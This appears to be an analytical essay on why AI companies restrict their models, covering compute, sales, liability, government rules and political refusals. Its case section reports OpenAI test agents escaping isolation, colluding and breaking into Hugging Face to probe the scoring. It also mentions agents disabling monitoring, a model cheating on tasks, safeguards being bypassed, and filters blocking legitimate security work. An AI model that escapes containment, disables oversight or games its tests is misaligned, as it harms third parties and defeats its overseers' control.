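The lag is also a poor measure of how alignment affects a model, because it depends on which models' weights companies choose to release. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and, two days later, the closed GPT-5. They scored 140.8 and 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, a slightly larger gap than the one between GPT-5 and its much later successor, GPT-5.5. Anyone who needed the weights of an OpenAI model had to use one that scored nine points lower, because OpenAI chose not to release the weights of GPT-5.

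### Rich companies with permissive models

The training figures that Epoch AI publishes don't fit very well with the idea that money explains the whole pattern. If it did, the companies with the most computing power would have the strongest and most restricted models, and poorer companies would have neither. Compute here is measured in trillions of trillions of operations.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Score on Epoch AI's index |
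|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much compute as the Qwen model released in the same month and scored less than two points higher, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even if the Grok 4 figure were five times too high, Grok 4 would still have used about twenty times as much compute as the Qwen model.

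Training compute also did not determine how willing the models were to help with abuses of power. Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were the two most compliant models in Hall's March test, although Grok 4 had used roughly 120 times as much training compute.

SpaceXAI, which makes one of the more permissive models, clearly had chips to spare for alignment work. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major company devoted entirely to AI that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In 2026 the company agreed to rent one of its data centres, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, which makes some of the strictest models. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, nearly half of what the company had in use in December 2025, and that the rent for it and part of a second site is up to $15 billion a year.

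Google is a less extreme case. DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, and by October 2026 Gemini 4 Argon had matched Claude Fable 5.1 in general ability, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Yet Google's models have had mixed results on safety tests, which a lack of money or skill can't easily explain.

Even so, data on four large American companies gives the common-cause explanation some support. From most computing power to least, they are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. In Gray Swan's December test of cheating, the order of their best models from least cheating to most is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. But a random ordering of four companies would match the computing-power order at least that closely one time in six, and using Google's worst model instead of its best lowers the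 correlation to 0.4.

Computing power doesn't guarantee capability either. Amazon is one of five companies that together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, but its best open model is about three months behind Moonshot's. Amazon may have put only a small part of its compute into its own models.

DeepSeek is the opposite case, a company with modest resources and high coding scores. This may be partly because following costs less than leading. A follower can see which ideas worked and skip many of the failed experiments, and it can train on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation. It should therefore be able to put a larger share of its research compute into final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of two Chinese developers and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, so the question remains open. If following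 is cheaper, money matters most for reaching a level of capability first, and a developer that can wait a few months needs much less of it.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, made Kimi K3 almost as resistant to Hall's requests as Claude Fable 5, so DeepSeek's small budget probably doesn't explain its low refusal rates. A large budget seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for training a model to refuse, though it may well be necessary for the more expensive layers of defence.

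### What developers chose

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The company delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as a reason for such a delay.

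*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the protections between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the result. Still, one would expect roughly the same of any model with public weights. As AISI explains, a developer can't make everyone who downloads a model run its filters and monitors or ban a user who misuses a private copy, and users can often train out the refusals that remain. A richer company that published its weights would face the same problem, so part of the link between capability and heavy alignment comes from the leading companies' decision to keep their best models closed.

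Founding aims probably influence these decisions too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation that must weigh profit against the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that the structure guarantees much. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the trust looks to Mowshowitz more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

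Anthropic's history is better evidence than its legal form. It published experiments on helpful and harmless assistants in 2021 and 2022, and even in 2023 its compute spending was about a ninetieth of the current annual rate. It was already well funded by ordinary standards, so its example doesn't show that alignment research is cheap. But it made alignment a priority long before it could afford today's training runs, which is hard to explain if companies add heavy alignment only once they are rich.

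## Products, liability and rules: why companies restrict their strongest models

A company needs a reason to align its models as well as the budget to do it. It may restrict a model because customers, courts or regulators would otherwise punish the company, or because it thinks the model has become dangerous. These two motives often produce the same refusals, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where they would lead to different decisions.

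### Selling one model to everyone

Training a frontier model costs the same however many people use it, so its developer has a strong reason to sell it as widely as possible. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes how widely one model can be used. The same model might run its maker's chatbot, a bank's customer service tool, another firm's coding assistant and a fiction-writing app. If it produces something banks or schools can't accept, its maker could lose those customers even though most other users would never notice.

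An invented example shows how this affects restrictions. Suppose 1,000 firms are considering a model that costs $1 million a year. With no restrictions, 700 buy it, and the other 300 stay away because they worry it will produce sexual or hateful text in front of their customers. If the developer trains it to refuse to write such text, 260 of the wary firms buy it and 40 of the original customers leave. Training it to refuse to write working exploits as well would win over 10 more wary firms but drive away 60 that do security work.

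| Restrictions (invented example) | Firms that buy | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | $700 million |
| Refuses sexual and hateful text | 920 | $920 million |
| Also refuses to write exploits | 870 | $870 million |

A developer that cared only about sales would add the first restriction and skip the second, which costs $50 million a year in lost sales. The risk of a lawsuit could change that. If writing exploits carried a 2% chance each year of an attack that cost the developer $5 billion in damages, the expected cost would be $100 million a year, and refusing would be worth the lost sales. For a weaker model with a 0.2% chance, the expected cost would be only $10 million, and refusing wouldn't pay. Fear of lawsuits can therefore lead even a company with no concern for safety to restrict its more capable models more heavily.

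Developers also have a commercial reason to restrict models less. The Oversight Board points out that a business building on a model can add its own rules but may find it much harder to override restrictions the developer trained in. For example, a bank can stop its customer service tool from discussing politics, but a publisher can't easily get a political thriller from a model trained to avoid politics. A developer that sold only to businesses might therefore do better with a permissive model and optional filters. The case for built-in restrictions is stronger when the same model also serves the public directly.

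### What buyers ask for

Business customers accounted for 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June, and more than 1,000 of them paid over $1 million a year, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026). PitchBook conservatively estimated that the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending 40% more in total, even after accounting for those who had left. Losing a customer over one embarrassing failure would therefore cost Anthropic more than that year's payment.

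Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns investors that a safety failure could damage businesses' trust in Anthropic, and that the damage could be greater now that models write code and operate computers. It also warns that stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. Both warnings are plausible, and together they suggest that investors want some restrictions, but not the maximum.

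Surveys of buyers give the commercial explanation less support. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. Their leading measures of success were higher productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). A model that refuses legitimate work does badly on both. But the survey covered how buyers judge AI after adopting it, and a bank might rule out an unreliable model before measuring productivity. Better evidence would come from asking customers who chose a competitor's model whether it won because it refused less or because it behaved better.

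According to the Oversight Board, the usage policies of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all prohibit users from breaking local laws. Such a rule may protect a company in court, but it is little evidence of how readily the company's model refuses requests.

### Companies that sell permissiveness

xAI, now SpaceXAI, is the main counterexample among large developers. Its policy states that it aims to "maximize" user control. In the Oversight Board's tests, Grok 4 Fast wrote every protest flyer and satirical poem that the researchers requested and almost never declined to give a political opinion. If broad sales required a cautious model, a company with SpaceXAI's resources should have had every reason to make one.

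Selling a permissive model can still make business sense. Once several competitors sell cautious models, customers who dislike refusals are underserved. In the invented example, a second developer could sell to the 100 firms that the first one drove away. Competition for customers then produces both strict and permissive models, so it can't by itself explain why the strict ones have usually been the most capable.

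Even Grok refuses some harmful requests. The Board also asked ten models, including Grok, for arguments and poems in favour of violence against governments, and they refused about 93% of these requests. Grok must have refused some of them, because the average couldn't have exceeded 90% if it had accepted them all. Hall's tests found that newer versions of Grok have also become stricter about helping with abuses of power. SpaceXAI may have learned that large customers wanted this, but lawsuits, regulators or its own concern about misuse could also explain the change.

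### Lawsuits and investigations

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment that should have been isolated and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and making deceptive promises about safety. Bonta wants a court to declare OpenAI's conduct a "public nuisance", order changes and take any profits from the disputed practices.

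Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and says the attack was one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

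No customer asked for the attack, so training ChatGPT to refuse more requests wouldn't have prevented it. The suit instead gives OpenAI a reason to contain and monitor its models during development. Other cases put more pressure on OpenAI to control what its models say to users. At least eight states had already sued the company, alleging that its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. Florida, the first to sue, accuses OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings and marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding its risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

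The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Each company received 50 pages of demands for documents, including records of security incidents, safeguards and marketing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

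These are two of the strictest developers, so restricting a model doesn't keep regulators away. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that advertises safety gives the FTC more promises to check. California's complaint also cites OpenAI's own reports, including one that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. Companies could respond to such cases by improving their safeguards, but they could also promise and publish less.

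Character.AI, a service for talking to AI companions, shows that a company can get into legal trouble without a frontier model. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used the service. Futurism reported in October 2026 that the company, once worth over $1 billion, had declared bankruptcy. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but other companies whose products attract lonely teenagers could face similar ones.

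Liability probably explains restrictions on advice about suicide better than it explains restrictions on the strongest models in particular, because a weak chatbot can encourage a vulnerable person to attempt suicide as easily as a strong one can. Liability gives a better reason to restrict the strongest models most when the risk is hacking, because the chance of serious harm increases with capability.

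### Refusing to criticise governments

Requests for protest flyers and satirical poems are a useful test of why companies restrict their models, because writing them takes little capability and poses no danger comparable to a weapon. Models should rarely refuse these requests if companies restrict them only to prevent serious harm, but might refuse more often if companies want to avoid offending governments or customers.

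In March 2026, the Oversight Board sent ten models from six companies seven kinds of political request. The requests covered four leaders or institutions in each of ten places, and the Board repeated each request five times. Technical failures reduced the planned 14,000 answers to 13,524. The researchers sent the requests from Australia to cloud servers mainly in the United States. They switched off the cloud providers' filters and told the models to follow instructions exactly.

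Two of the requests were for a flyer criticising a leader or institution and a limerick satirising one. On average, the models refused 34% of these requests for Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. For Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, they refused 14%. The averages conceal large differences between models:

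| Model | Refusals for permissive places | Refusals for restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Each figure comes from about 200 requests, so chance can't explain a gap as large as Sonnet's. Several models were less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism, even when the user was in another country, but the results don't show why.

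A company might train a model this way to protect its sales in Thailand or Saudi Arabia. But Google's two models behaved very differently, which would be odd if Google had a single policy of pleasing foreign governments. Suzor, a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that poor checking by companies could explain many of the refusals without deliberate censorship. Training text could also be responsible. A model trained on many reports of people going to prison for insulting the Thai king might learn to associate the subject with danger, and general safety training could then lead it to refuse.

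Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, but a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of how its maker trained it. Sonnet said it couldn't make protest flyers about any world leader, yet it wrote all five that the researchers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III.

The refusals about Taiwan are hard to explain as deference to local law, because Taiwan allows such criticism. Sonnet refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% and 47.5%, respectively. A general habit of avoiding sensitive politics would fit these figures better than an effort to follow each country's rules.

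The results for Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2 are also evidence against the safety explanation. Both models resisted almost none of Hall's scenarios about helping someone seize or abuse power, yet they refused about a third of the requests to criticise restrictive governments. A developer trying to prevent political repression would want its model to resist abuses of power and help people criticise such governments.

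The evidence of deliberate design is stronger when models are asked for political opinions. When the Board asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a user should support a government, the models refused 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive places. Claude and some Gemini models often declined, while Grok, Llama and DeepSeek almost never did. The Board thinks developers' choices probably explain these differences. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. That would suit a company with customers in every party, but Anthropic may also think even-handedness is right in itself.

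### China's content rules

China regulates some of these subjects directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require AI services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state, discriminatory content and other unlawful material. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it must not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

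China's chatbot rules depend on what a model says and whether the public can use it. A weak chatbot and a frontier model face the same limits on criticising the Communist Party, so the rules give companies no reason to restrict their strongest models most. They also do little to explain how a model handles a request for a working exploit, where the differences between strong and weak models would matter most.

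Such rules could explain why DeepSeek V3.2 is more cautious about criticising governments than about helping someone abuse power, but Llama shows the same pattern and isn't made by a Chinese company. The Board's figures also combine all five restrictive countries, so they can't isolate the effect of China's rules on DeepSeek.

### When capability triggers safeguards

The largest American developers have policies that require stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High in a dangerous subject until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

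The Critical rule is hard to explain as a way to attract customers, since it covers models that may never be offered to customers. But it leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. An internal safety group recommends which safeguards are necessary, and the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a similar policy, first published in September 2023, which calls for safeguards in proportion to the risks the company identifies. The policy predates the FTC's subpoenas and California's suit by about three years, so they can't have prompted it, though the company may have expected something like them.

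Some of these promises now overlap with legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says its internal practices go further than current law requires. As legal duties expand, it will be harder to tell which safeguards a company would have adopted without them.

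Anthropic's recent decisions are better evidence of a safety motive because a company that wanted only to maximise this year's revenue would be unlikely to delay products it could probably sell. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

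Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be careful. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a serious cyberattack using its model would have been disastrous for the sale. It could afford to wait, with $131 billion on hand according to an October report by Mowshowitz. Concern for safety could explain the pause, but a cautious company thinking about profits over several years might also have paused.

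### Government limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government banned non-citizens from using it or Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. The government reportedly imposed the ban because Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards that let the model search for software flaws.

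Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said other public models could give an attacker just as much help. It still built a system to detect and block such attempts, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. This is one of the clearest cases of capability leading to restrictions, because the government acted on a dangerous ability and the model returned after Anthropic strengthened a safeguard. But it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the government hadn't acted.

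The government's intervention was less forceful in OpenAI's case. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked for time to run safety tests. It released the model publicly on July 9, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. OpenAI called the restriction temporary and said the government shouldn't make such arrangements normal practice.

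The government's concern was hacking. METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, but this didn't stop the release. A restriction based on capability can therefore barely affect a model that behaves badly on ordinary work, provided that its dangerous abilities have enough safeguards.

Officials disagree about how much power the government was using. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI needed no permission and that companies decide when to release models. A June 2 executive order bars mandatory federal licensing. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. According to *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week*, Lutnick's department also approved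 OpenAI's launch after further testing.

*GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners* summarises criticism from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who argues that the order's request for 30-day reviews has in effect created a licensing system without clear safety standards and could help competitors in China. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate before its next release for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. If companies expect such orders, they have a commercial reason to add safeguards before they are asked to.

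In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an AI accord with the White House. Their December meeting set the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. They must have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

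The controls are supposed to monitor alignment and stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments also apply to whole companies rather than to models above a capability threshold. If Grok behaves noticeably better after January, the accord might be part of the reason, because SpaceX will have accepted the same commitments as its stricter rivals while its customers will not have obviously changed.

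### Telling the motives apart

Commercial and safety motives would lead a company to act differently in at least five situations. The commercial column assumes the company cares about sales and the cost of lawsuits, and the safety column assumes it mainly wants to prevent serious harm.

| Situation | Commercial motive | Safety motive |
|---|---|---|
| An output offends buyers but endangers nobody | Restrict it | Leave it alone |
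| Paying customers want dangerous help | Allow it unless legal costs exceed sales | Restrict it |
| Only employees can use the model | Use few safeguards | Use safeguards wherever the model could do harm |
| A cheaper, weaker model reaches the same public | Keep the restrictions on offensive output | Drop restrictions on dangers the model can't create |
| A rival offers the same dangerous ability | Loosen restrictions to keep customers | Keep them where they still prevent harm |

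The commercial motive fits the refusals to give political opinions, because such opinions offend some users but rarely endanger anyone. The safety motive fits Astra's refusal to write exploits for security professionals and Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview off general sale, though fear of liability could also explain both. Any of the three motives could explain why both companies give vetted users looser access, since these users are better customers and lower risks.

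Models used inside a company may provide the best test of whether safety motivates its restrictions, because internal use brings in no sales and the public rarely sees it. OpenAI's Critical threshold formally covers internal use, but the Hugging Face attack came from experimental models, and agents inside OpenAI were able to disable monitoring. These failures suggest that OpenAI's internal protection had fallen behind its models' abilities. That is evidence against a strong safety motive, though a company can also fail at something it sincerely wants to do.

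Anthropic's handling of biology questions is some evidence that safety is a motive for restricting the strongest models. Fable passes these questions to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so Anthropic evidently thinks the same question needs less protection when a weaker model answers it. A company worried mainly about embarrassing headlines would have little reason to make this distinction.

Moonshot's decision to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability at or below the level of existing frontier models is more ambiguous. It may be a reasonable way to limit additional harm, but it also means each competitor's release raises the level Moonshot considers acceptable, which is close to what we would expect if the motive were commercial.

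Safety can also be a selling point. The State of AI, an industry news site, argues that Anthropic's warnings about AI have helped the company stand out from its competitors and attract employees. If customers pay more for a developer they trust, a sincere company and a calculating one may behave the same way for years, until a safeguard costs money and earns no goodwill.

### What competition does to both motives

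Competition can lead companies to weaken a restriction they would all prefer to keep. In the invented example, refusing to write exploits drove away 60 firms and attracted 10. Suppose a rival then offers an equally capable model that writes them, and 200 firms leave instead of 60. The restriction now costs $190 million a year, more than the $100 million it saves in expected damages. A company that cares only about profit will drop it, and one that keeps it for safety will pay almost four times as much as before.

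In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warns that commercial incentives can start a "race to the bottom". Anthropic says its answer is to get companies to compete on safety. That can work for faults customers notice, such as an agent deleting files, but it works less well for weak safeguards against helping people make bioweapons, because most customers will never test those safeguards and their failure mainly endangers other people.

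According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accepted that the company's safety work was sincere but said it was hard to protect while competitors were moving. OpenAI had shown signs of this pressure earlier. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said automation had helped the company find a good balance. Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, but a company in a hurry has less time to investigate a strange result.

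Critics say Anthropic's own rules have weakened. *Longitudinal review*, from an anonymous site hostile to the company, points out that Anthropic's scaling policy once promised to pause training if a model crossed certain thresholds without adequate safeguards. A revision in February 2026 turned some of the main commitments into public goals. The site attributes the change to competitive pressure. Anthropic said it made the change because parts of its earlier approach hadn't worked.

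Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October share filing that the company wouldn't slow down alone and expected to lose to its rivals if it fell behind in using AI to improve AI. A month later, Anthropic paused general releases and delayed its next training run without waiting for its rivals. The six-week delay was short for a company with $131 billion, and a smaller developer might not be able to afford even that.

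## Case reports: what users give up to gain control

Restrictions that apply to every customer also affect customers with a good reason to want the restricted help. In July 2026, while the model-sharing site Hugging Face was investigating a break-in, the services that sell the strongest models blocked its requests for help, so it finished the work with a weaker model on its own machines.

### The break-in

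The attackers were OpenAI's own AI agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), had turned off their guardrails. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They mostly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored, and they went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

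Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to it. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The three researchers were studying the agents, so the best source on the defence is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026).

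Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine alerts. The agents had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models, but it was still checking whether they had accessed customers' data.

The company needed to work out from a log of more than 17,000 actions what had happened in what order, which credentials the attacker had touched, and which actions were decoys. It first sent the log to frontier models through their makers' commercial services, but the log was full of real attack commands and the services blocked it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

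Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours and says it would usually take days. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing the attack with open-source models when OpenAI's staff got in touch.

### What Hugging Face lost and gained

The company had to use a less capable model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 seven months before the break-in, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 five months before it.

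It's hard to say how much this mattered, because nobody has published a comparison with a stronger model on the same log. Sorting a log is probably easier than discovering a new security flaw, so a weaker model may have been enough. But models do make mistakes at this kind of work. Wijk and colleagues, who had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, call those agents "often-unreliable". Hugging Face gives no error rate for GLM-5.2, but it began replacing credentials more widely than the analysis required, which would limit the damage if the model had missed one.

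In return, Hugging Face could give the model any material it liked, and none of the attack data or stolen credentials left its systems. Even if Fable had helped, Hugging Face would have had to send those credentials to Anthropic, which keeps Fable users' data for 30 days.

This kind of control also requires hardware. In the comments on the disclosure, one reader asked whether a small company without a powerful server could do the same. Another replied that four small desktop AI machines could run GLM-5.2 well enough. That reply isn't a test result, and even if it's right, a company that had to buy and set up the machines during an attack would lose valuable time.

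### Training or filters?

Hugging Face blames the providers' "safety guardrails", which could mean refusals trained into the models or separate filters that check requests. Filters seem more likely, because Hugging Face says its requests were blocked. glia.ca's *A Chronological Overview of the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* also describes a classifier in front of Fable 5 that sends questions about hacking to more restricted models.

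The responses would help show whether filters or training blocked the requests, but Hugging Face didn't publish them. An error message or a switch to another model would indicate a filter, while a written explanation of why the model wouldn't help would suggest training. If filters were responsible, the models could have done the work, and the providers could have made an exception for Hugging Face without retraining them.

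Removing the filters and leaving the decision to the model might not have helped, because the log contains the same commands whether an investigator or an attacker submits it. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests containing live attack code, 9,900 from defenders and 100 from attackers. If it can't tell them apart and blocks 95% of each, it blocks 95 requests from attackers and 9,405 from defenders. It can't do much better without knowing who sent each request.

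Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an attack. Willison drew the stronger conclusion that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software. In this case, the attacking models had their guardrails off, while the models the defenders tried first had theirs on.

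Hugging Face tried to use a frontier model and had to settle for a weaker one, so the trade-off between capability and control can affect real work. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, since a security team whose requests go through has no reason to publish a report about it. Estimating a rate would require providers to count the legitimate requests they block.

A similar case may have occurred that month. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Moonshot's Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. Sacks was arguing against limits on American models at the time, and without the original requests it's impossible to tell whether rewording them slightly would have avoided the refusals.

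### Why American companies use Chinese models

Most companies that choose open-weight models use them for much more ordinary work. On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Its main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. The committees' Republican chairmen had begun the investigation in April.

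Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how three companies use Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. One runs an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

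The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China give cost, customisation and near-frontier performance as the main reasons for adoption, and don't list fewer refusals among them. In an April letter to Airbnb, they quoted its chief executive, Brian Chesky, as saying that the company relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". If every exchange and summary cost Airbnb one cent more, its bill would rise by $3,300 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. A model that summarises complaints about late check-ins would also rarely have reason to refuse.

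Anysphere's choice looks more like a search for control than for a model without safeguards, because it wanted a model it could train further. DoorDash's motives are less clear. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen suggest that companies in general may want capability, lower costs and customisation. DoorDash told them it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so most of what it does with them probably doesn't require unusually permissive models.

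On this evidence, none of the three was clearly avoiding alignment. Airbnb was avoiding a higher price, Anysphere wanted a model it could retrain, and DoorDash probably had several reasons. The committees chose these companies as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each motive is among all companies. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over a year, but download counts don't show why people wanted the models.

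Price and control are also hard to separate. Airbnb and DoorDash paid Chinese developers nothing because the weights were public. A better test would be to offer both companies a closed model at the same total cost, with the same options for retraining. If they still preferred Qwen, they would have to value something else, such as privacy or freedom from the developer's decisions.

### The security objections

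The chairmen worry that Chinese models could become as hard to remove as Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. New licences from some Chinese developers require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company could keep using weights it had already downloaded, but it might have trouble getting the next version.

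Another objection is that these models may behave badly in ways that ordinary tests miss. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to independent researchers cited by the committees, some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This could matter a lot for a coding tool, and users may not know which model they are relying on. Cursor's users, for example, learned which model Composer 2 was built on only after an outside developer identified it.

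The committees also cite US agencies' conclusion that six Chinese developers copied capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. If that's right, Chinese models are cheap partly because American companies paid for some of the research. Privacy is less of a concern for the companies in the report, since the committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

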